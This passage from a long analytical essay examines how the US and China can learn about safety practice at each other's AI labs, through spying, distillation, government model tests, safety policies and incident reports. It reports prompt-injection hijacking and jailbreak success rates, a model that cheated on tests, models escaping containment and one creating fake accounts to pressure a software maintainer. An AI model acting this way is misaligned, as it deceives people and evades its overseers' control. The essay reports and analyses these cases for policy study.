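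Leaked remarks by a lab's leader can help reveal its intentions in a way that chip counts can't, because the speaker is the one who decides what the lab does. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from the newsletter Tech Buzz China, analyses a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to the newsletter, the transcript covers Huawei's AI systems, DeepSeek's computing infrastructure, how DeepSeek trains and deploys models, and the future of Chinese AI hardware. Safety testing isn't among the topics listed, but the newsletter focused on hardware, so the omission may reflect its priorities as much as Liang's.

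### Intercepts, break-ins and informants

Governments say little about their secret collection on AI labs, so most of what follows is about what these methods can do in principle.

Intelligence services can learn about a rival's intentions by intercepting phone calls, messages and data in transit. An email from a minister to a lab's founder could settle a question that analysts had debated for a year. Interception could also expose a safety shortcut, for example if a manager wrote to a colleague that the tests would have to wait until after the launch. But it only works if someone puts the decision into words on a channel the service can read. Staff who sit in the same room may never do so, and encryption protects much of what they do write.

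Someone who breaks into a lab's network can get stored files as well as messages. An intruder who copied the weights could run the model and measure its abilities before release, which no public source allows. An intruder could also get the dated test logs and access records that are the best evidence of safety practice, though there isn't much sign that hackers want these records. In September 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers with a range of motives were targeting "proprietary AI models and source code", according to *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. A thief can sell or use a model, but test results are worth much less to anyone who isn't worried about safety.

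An informant on a lab's staff can in principle help with every question a government has about the lab, from whether a hidden project exists to how its leaders behave when a test fails. Employees remember arguments that were never recorded, and they know whether the person with authority to halt a training run would be willing to do so. An informant is probably the best source a foreign government could have on the informal parts of safety practice, although one employee sees only part of a lab.

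Insiders have been accused of taking more commercial material. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing hundreds of files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while secretly working for Chinese companies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* on a July 2026 House Intelligence Committee hearing about foreign spying on American labs. Former officials told the committee that defences against theft were weak and that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

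### Questioning a rival's models

A lab can also learn from a rival's model through distillation, in which it collects a stronger model's answers to a very large number of prompts and trains its own model on them. This is an ordinary research technique when the lab owns the stronger model or has permission to copy it, but American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models.

On 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling rivals' models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that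 disguised who was asking. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

The advisory is unusually detailed for a public document. Moonshot supposedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) highlights the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million, which they called misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained by distillation. If they are right, anyone who used that figure to judge how cheaply a Chinese lab could build a frontier model underestimated the cost.

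Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies date one period of DeepSeek's copying from late 2024 to mid-2025, but their list of models for that period includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These look like careless errors in an otherwise quite specific document, and the main accusation doesn't depend on them. OpenAI and Anthropic had already blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for large-scale distillation earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

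The American companies' own records probably supplied much of the evidence. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described one attack of 100,000 queries. But the agencies also judged that the Chinese government "likely" knew what the Chinese companies were doing. Server logs could hardly have shown this, so the agencies must have had some other basis, whether secret sources or a general view of how Chinese companies and officials deal with each other.

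China's embassy in Washington described the accusations of distillation as a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them unfounded. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

Distillation is mainly a way to copy a rival's abilities, but it also produces some information about the rival's model. A lab that sends millions of prompts learns what the model is good at and which requests it refuses, much as an official tester of a released model would. The lab doesn't learn what the developer tested before release, or how staff used the model before customers could.

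A company whose model is being copied may learn more than the copier. When a Chinese lab asks an American model for help with legal work, mathematics or software engineering on a huge scale, the American company can see what the lab is trying to improve. The agencies' lists of what each firm extracted give a rough picture of what each was building. The agencies recommended that American companies pool such records and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make copying less worthwhile. This might work commercially, but it could also leave a Chinese model with faults that its developers don't know about, a problem for anyone worried about accidents at foreign labs.

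### What the two governments are looking for

Neither government has publicly described any of these efforts as an attempt to learn how safely the other's labs work. The American efforts are mostly meant to protect the US lead in AI.

The White House came closest to addressing safety in an April 2026 memorandum by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. Kratsios wrote that distillation allowed foreign companies to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This is a safety concern because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But some of the safeguards Kratsios had in mind were political, such as guardrails that keep a model's output "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", a phrase Axios quotes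 from the memorandum. His proposed response also focused on copying. The White House would share information on foreign distillation attempts with American companies, ASIS International reports.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that American agencies prioritise, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may have implications for national security. A Chinese lab that lost control of a model would qualify. But the recommendation doesn't mention safety practices, and an agency could follow it just by counting chips and estimating abilities. The detailed list of what American agencies should collect is classified and may include safety.

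In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on six AI risks in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Chen's first concern was the threat to political and ideological security, and the other risks included espionage and data leaks. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that endangered China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

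For a spy chief, this is a warning about what American models can do in hostile hands. A Chinese official could also worry about containment. If a model can break into a power grid, Beijing has a strong interest in whether the American lab that built it keeps it properly contained, even if nobody in Washington wishes China any harm. Chen's warning would give the ministry a good reason to look into the containment and security of American labs, but the risks that Martin reports from the article are mainly misuse, spying and American dominance.

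In the latest American effort, the CIA is sharing top-secret intelligence on China's AI work with leading American AI companies to help them keep their lead, the Washington Post reported on 8 December 2026. The briefings appear to break with a long-standing policy that spy agencies don't give foreign trade secrets to American companies for competitive advantage, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026) reports that the CIA has set up a new unit for the purpose. Officials justified the change by saying that China had used its own spies to obtain American secrets for Chinese companies. The American companies reportedly include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but the Post could not confirm which were taking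 part or how much they were being told. The CIA declined to comment.

Mao Ning replied the next day that American intelligence agencies were blurring the line between security and competition, and that stealing commercial secrets disrupted the world economy. Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026) also reports Mao's promise to protect the rights of Chinese companies. American officials may not take the complaint very seriously, given what they say about China's own spying. But it points to a practical problem, because a Chinese lab that believes whatever the CIA learns will reach its competitors has a commercial reason to hide its test results along with everything else.

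The briefings could also affect how American labs behave. In the race models, a leader that discovers a rival close behind tends to cut its own safety precautions to stay ahead. A nervous executive who hears that a Chinese lab is two months behind would react in much the same way, and officials who give briefings to help preserve a lead have every reason to emphasize how small it is. Hearing that the Chinese lab tests its models thoroughly might calm the executive, but nobody outside the briefings knows whether the CIA has collected that information or would think to share it.

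## What published models, safety policies and incident reports reveal

A government can learn a fair amount about safety at a foreign lab without spying on it. It can test the models the lab releases, read what the lab publishes about its precautions and accidents, and listen to any employees who resign and explain why in public. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so Americans can test them thoroughly, but the labs disclose little about how they work. American labs disclose a lot, including some embarrassing accidents, but keep their best models on their own servers.

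### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, usually examines Chinese open-weight models by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, so the developer can't watch the tests or change the model halfway through. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

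The security results are more informative about safety. In a hijacking attack, someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on people's login details. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

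DeepSeek evidently hadn't made the model hard to misuse. But a foreign government would still not know whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or had run them and released the model despite the results.

In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, but its results show that such estimates depend heavily on the choice of test. The table gives some of these results as the percentage of tasks solved.

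| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly private | 79 | 63 | 46 |

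V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the first two benchmarks but was 16 or 17 points behind on the two that DeepSeek could hardly have trained for. It also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so familiarity with the questions can't fully explain why it did better on some benchmarks than others.

To turn the scores into months, CAISI uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model solves the task with probability

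1/(1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates the ability scores that best fit all the results, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models that were two months old, so the choice of tests accounts for about six months of the eight-month gap.

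### The models of summer 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without publishing any results on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In CAISI's tests, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a much better result than DeepSeek's the year before. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw, without stating any bad purpose. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

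Moonshot's Kimi K3 had even weaker safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting anything CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked of it. One of their tests was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. NIST cautions that the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to break into. The two institutes published these results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so governments can get at least some of this information while a model can still be recalled.

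Several testers reached broadly similar conclusions about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, an AI security company, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions and sometimes cheated to get the right answer, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Japan's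 AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

It is less clear how much harm follows from this. By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, took this as a reason to doubt the case for banning them. But a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Two US House committees cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks that autumn used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

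The gap in hacking ability is also narrowing. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

### Are the tests fair?

There are reasons to be suspicious of the testers. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, responded to the 2025 DeepSeek report by saying that "American AI dominates", and CAISI's duties include helping to secure American leadership in AI. The report also measured how often models repeated Chinese government narratives, which has more to do with propaganda than with accidents. Anthropic sells a competitor to GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in showing that cheap, free-to-download models are dangerous.

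The design of the tests can also favour American models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards (the filters a company runs around a model) when measuring abilities, and switched them on when measuring safety. Ordinary customers can't buy an American model that is both as capable as it was without the filters and as safe as it was with them. GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's servers throughout, without any filters that Z.ai uses on its own service. Each choice is reasonable on its own, since someone worried about a model's abilities wants to know the maximum, and a criminal who downloads GLM-5.2 won't install Z.ai's filters. CAISI acknowledges that testing through Z.ai's own service might have given different results, especially on safety.

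The measurements look fairly careful, though, and a Chinese official could reasonably take them seriously while ignoring Lutnick. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before testing V4 Pro, used the developers' recommended settings, and reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with Z.ai's special prompt, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It also published results favorable to the Chinese companies: V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

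### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have tested American models too, but there is no Chinese series comparable to CAISI's. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether a model acting as an agent could set up a working copy of itself without human help. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in nine. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered American and Chinese models and seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. None of the models crossed the laboratory's "red lines", its thresholds for intolerable risk.

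Both studies are old by the standards of 2026, and neither treats American models as a special danger. The Fudan team could download Llama, but a Chinese tester can't download Claude or GPT. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so the tester would have to send a very large number of unusual requests through an intermediary. This would look a lot like distillation to the American company, which might well block the accounts and report an attack even if Beijing was only checking whether the model was safe.

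A foreign tester is also largely limited to what the company chooses to sell, and can't switch off the filters to find out what the underlying model can do. American companies have good commercial and security reasons for these restrictions, but as a result Beijing has to rely much more on what American labs publish about themselves.

### Published safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that links a model's abilities to the precautions it needs. The details differ and change often, but generally, if tests suggest a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards before going further. The companies also publish long reports on their tests of new models. A foreign government can compare a company's reports with its policy to see whether the company has followed it, at least on paper.

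Chinese companies publish less of this, and the closest Chinese equivalent comes mainly from outside the leading companies. In 2025, the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It has red lines like those in the laboratory's tests and lower "yellow lines" meant as early warnings.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In July 2025, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, as Z.ai was then called, both failed. That December, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received a D or D−. Two American companies, xAI and Meta, also scored in that lowest range, so the grades don't divide neatly by country. Publishing more raises a company's grade, and the institute noted that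 Chinese companies have less of a tradition of voluntary disclosure and face more regulation. A low grade may therefore reflect poor safety practices or only a lack of disclosure.

Z.ai disclosed more about safety over the summer of 2026. It had published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, but for GLM-5.3 it published scores on two hacking benchmarks and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai also said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train the model to reject malicious tasks.

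Two of these three protections, screening and monitoring, work only on Z.ai's own servers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. That leaves only the model's own training, and tests by Anthropic and others suggest that this protection was weak. Z.ai may have done everything it announced without making the downloaded model much safer. The public also doesn't know what the security partners told Z.ai during those two weeks, or whether a bad result could have stopped the release.

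Moonshot tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. It removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit the model's knowledge of hacking, a precaution that remains in effect wherever the weights are run. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the model lost about a sixth of the improvement and was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

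The figures are more useful to a foreign analyst than a general promise. They show that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, measured a dangerous ability, accepted a small drawback to reduce it and published how small the reduction was. They also suggest that Moonshot had, and may still have, another version that scored 90.5%.

### Incident reports

The labs themselves published the most revealing documents about American safety practice in 2026. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September, then published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four of them. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic partly blamed the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were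 real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

In another case, during a test by AISI in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), and Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment. A Chinese reader could learn from these documents how a leading American lab's containment failed, how long the failure went unnoticed and what the model did with the opportunity, and no known spying operation has produced comparable information.

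OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers several safety practices that are normally among the hardest to see. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models with no live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. The invented company Pellam had skipped the review before staff use.

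This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't verify the 35-second figure. But an 11-day pause is better evidence than a written policy, because OpenAI gave up time on its most valuable work. It shows that someone at the company had the authority to halt training and used it at least once.

### Departing staff

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

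Robinson's complaint probably deserves more weight than most, because few people would know better how the published reports compared with the work behind them. But neither public warning, as reported, identifies a specific test that someone skipped. An analyst can infer from them that experienced insiders distrust the labs' judgement, but that is far from proof of a safety shortcut. People who resign in protest are also not a random sample of staff.

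Fewer insiders may be in a position to report on the frontier AI companies in future. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to leave these companies. If many did, outsiders would learn a lot at first and then very little for a long time, because the people most likely to notice a shortcut and object to it would be gone.

### Is there comparable disclosure in China?

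No leading Chinese lab appears to have published anything like Anthropic's account of its own accidents, and no resignation from a Chinese lab has had a similar effect. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's figures are real disclosures, but they concern precautions the companies chose to advertise. When agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed some of the cases themselves, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Independent security researchers broke the news about Kimi K3.

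The Chinese government may know more than it publishes. Since 2023 it has required companies to assess the security of AI services offered to the public and to register those services with the Cyberspace Administration. Regulators don't publish the assessments, which in any case deal heavily with political content. A foreign government therefore can't tell whether Chinese labs have had fewer accidents, have failed to notice them or have reported them privately.

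A simple count of published incidents is very misleading. Anthropic found its first cases by searching its old test records, and a lab that never searched would have nothing to report. An official in Beijing who relied on the count would conclude that American labs were the careless ones, and an official in Washington who assumed the worst about Chinese labs' silence would have no better evidence. If rivals and regulators use every admission against the company that makes it, other companies will be tempted to say less.

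### Internal models and hidden behaviour

A lab's released model may be well behind its best one. Anthropic publicly announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders of important software, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The research model behind OpenAI's September pause was not on sale either, and the public learned of its escape only because OpenAI chose to report it. A foreign tester who relied on released models would not have tested either one, even though OpenAI's model was a safety problem while it was still inside the lab.

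The delay matters much more for accidents inside the lab, which can happen weeks before CAISI downloads the model, than for measuring public misuse, which can't start until the model is released.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them.

Congress also has doubts about testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report, "Beijing's AI Playbook", on 20 November 2026. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, such as the customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen that Airbnb runs for customer support. The committees obtained documents, including internal evaluation records, from Airbnb, DoorDash and the programming company Anysphere, and received classified briefings.

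One of the five findings by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner is that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They also point out that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model, which then carries the original's behaviour into other products. Someone testing such a product might not know that it contains a Chinese model, let alone which one.

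Earlier research on DeepSeek-R1 found behaviour that an ordinary test would miss. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike found that the model normally wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time. The figure rose to 27% when researchers told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line, in which case DeepSeek may not have known about it either.

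The committees also claim it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas such as hacking. This is fair, since GLM-5.3 built working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only about four months earlier. The committees want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). That would probably catch more faults like the one CrowdStrike found.

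The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an investigation that concentrated on where Chinese models come from, how their developers trained them, whether the developers used distillation and how companies obtain the models. Its stated subjects did not include whether Chinese developers test for loss of control or could stop a training run that went wrong, so the investigation would provide much less information about safety at the labs.

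## Why espionage gives weak evidence about safety

The records that would show whether a foreign lab skipped its safety tests are mostly private, so a government may be tempted to steal them. There are several arguments against relying on theft. Safety practice is what many people at a lab do from day to day, which leaves little for a spy to find, so finding nothing reveals little. Whatever the spy does find may be old or planted. The government usually can't show it to anyone else, and its own analysts tend to fill gaps in the evidence with what they already believed. Theft can also transfer some of the rival's technology and make the rival more secretive. All of these arguments can reasonably be disputed, and history supports some better than others.

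### Conduct leaves few traces

Most safety shortcuts happen in software or office routine. They often consist of an omission, such as a test nobody ran or an alert nobody read, and they don't require the uranium, factories and test site that a secret bomb programme does. States can check compliance with an agreement through national technical means, which are their own satellites, intercepts and other remote collection. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), these can detect large data centres and odd patterns in energy use, hardware imports and payments, but are much worse at detecting violations in software or determined concealment.

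Knowledge of a shortcut is also spread among staff, so an intelligence service that recruits one employee may learn only part of what happened. This could easily have been the case at Pellam, the invented company that tested its model before release but not before its own engineers used it.

A hacker who reached a lab's test records could learn far more about its safety than a satellite could. The records would show that a test ran, but they might not show how hard anyone tried to make the model misbehave. Hacking also works worst on careful labs, because protecting model weights is one of the most important safety practices, and a lab that does it well makes its other practices harder for a foreign intelligence service to see. Baker and colleagues point out that better security for AI systems could make hacking less useful for checking on them.

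### What an empty search is worth

A made-up example shows how little a failed search proves. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival lab cuts corners on safety. A source in the lab looks for records of safety tests and finds none. If the lab does cut corners, the source would find nothing 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the source would still find nothing 60% of the time, because the records may be on a system that the source can't open. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the new probability that the lab cuts corners:

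(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The official's confidence in the suspicion has risen from 50% to 60%, which is hardly enough to justify an accusation. The size of the increase depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

Now suppose inspectors have the right to ask for the records. A careful lab can nearly always produce them, so failing to produce them is much stronger evidence of carelessness. If 80% of careless labs would fail and only 8% of careful ones would, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the official's estimate that the lab is careless rises from 50% to 91%. The table shows how the same two pieces of evidence affect officials who start with different beliefs.

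| Belief that the lab cuts corners | After the source finds no records | After the lab fails the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 53% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

After a failed search, a trusting official and a suspicious one will still disagree almost as much as before, because the search gives neither much reason to change their mind.

Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, and a defender of espionage could point out that services rarely rely on one source. Six independent searches with a ratio of 1.5 each would together be slightly stronger evidence than the inspection, and would take the official from 50% to 92%. But if all six sources lack access to the same server, the sixth failure to find anything adds almost nothing to the first, and an analyst who counts them separately will be 92% sure on evidence that supports about 60%.

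The official would learn more from finding the records. On the same numbers, a source finds them in 40% of careful labs and 10% of careless ones, so finding them would lower the official's suspicion that the lab is careless from 50% to 20%. In this example, espionage can give stronger evidence that a lab is careful than that it is careless, provided the records are genuine.

### Planted and stale evidence

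A careless lab that expects spies has a reason to plant convincing test records for them to find. If the source would then find records in 40% of careless labs, the same rate as in careful ones, finding them is not evidence of safety, and the official's estimate stays at 50%. A failed search is not evidence either, since it is now equally likely in both kinds of lab.

Human sources can have reasons to mislead. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes suggestions that Iraqi security services planted some of the human intelligence on Iraq, while exiles and defectors may have offered other material to influence American policy. An engineer might exaggerate a lab's failings to get money or asylum, or because they sincerely want AI development to stop.

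Even genuine evidence goes out of date quickly. A stolen test report covers one version of a model, which the lab may replace within weeks. OpenAI changed its containment procedures after a research model escaped, so a copy stolen in August 2026 would have been out of date by November.

Intelligence services can test a source against facts they already have and compare the source's story with intercepts or stolen files. This helps most with claims about things that leave other evidence, such as the number of chips in a building. The services may have nothing to compare with an informant's account of what a manager said about a failed test.

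### Evidence that a government can't show

Suppose an informant tells the CIA that a Chinese lab released a model without testing it. If American officials publish the details, Chinese investigators could work out who talked. If they publish only the conclusion, Beijing will deny it, and other countries will have to decide whom to trust. The lab can't answer a charge whose evidence it hasn't seen, even if there is an innocent explanation.

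Secrecy makes good news just as hard to trust. An American company that fears a careless Chinese rival would have to take the CIA's word that the rival tests its models thoroughly, and believe that the agency would report good news as readily as bad.

Governments sometimes publish intelligence. The American advisory on Chinese distillation was detailed, but much of its evidence probably came from companies' own servers, so publishing it put few spies at risk. A government can also act on secret evidence without proving it to anyone, for example by warning its hospitals about a badly tested model. Stolen evidence may be good enough for a quiet precaution like this, but it is much less suitable for making a public accusation or persuading the country's own companies to slow down.

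*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, expects its parties to spy on one another anyway and would use the results to supplement and check the work of its own monitoring body. It would not give that body an intelligence service, which it describes as unprecedented and unnecessary. It also acknowledges that states may miss secret projects even with all this intelligence gathering.

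### The cost of stealing it

A lab's test logs are often kept close to material that a competitor would want, so someone who can read them may also be able to copy the model weights, the training code or the methods that testers use to draw out dangerous abilities. In the Armstrong race model, a theft that narrows the leader's advantage can increase the danger even if the thief only wanted reassurance about safety.

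An intelligence service could order its hackers to copy only the safety records. I doubt any lab would believe this, and it would have no way to check.

Lab staff who discover a break-in will probably restrict access and publish less, so the spying government may lose some of the voluntary disclosures that were its best evidence. A government caught hacking a lab would also find it harder to persuade that lab to admit inspectors. The United States and China each already assume that the other is spying, so routine collection probably does little further damage to trust, but a break-in that reaches a leading lab's weights would probably do more.

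### Kyshtym: reading a rival through one's own habits

In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet nuclear weapons plant near Kyshtym, in the Ural mountains. The CIA heard about the explosion within months, but the accounts were muddled. The table gives four of the agency's reports, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission re-released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2021).

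| Date of report | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels fair | An accidental atomic explosion in spring 1958 killed several score people |
| March 1959 | Deleted from the released copy | An unspecified accident in winter 1957 led to the closure of food shops in one town |
| August 1959 | Deleted from the released copy | An accident some time before June 1959 contaminated the soil, and the authorities moved people away |
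| February 1961 | Someone who had worked in the region | An explosion in March 1958 wrecked part of the plant; it may have been nuclear or chemical |

All four sources were right that something serious had happened, but none identified the waste tank. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, wrote publicly that buried nuclear waste had exploded. That December, CIA analysts looked for a waste site near Blagoveshchensk, a town on the opposite side of the Urals from the explosion, and found nothing.

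Medvedev got further with published science. He reasoned that Soviet ecologists would have used the contaminated land for research, and he used the plants and animals described in their journal articles to work out where it was. Researchers at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, reviewed more than 150 such articles in 1979 and agreed that a large contaminated area existed.

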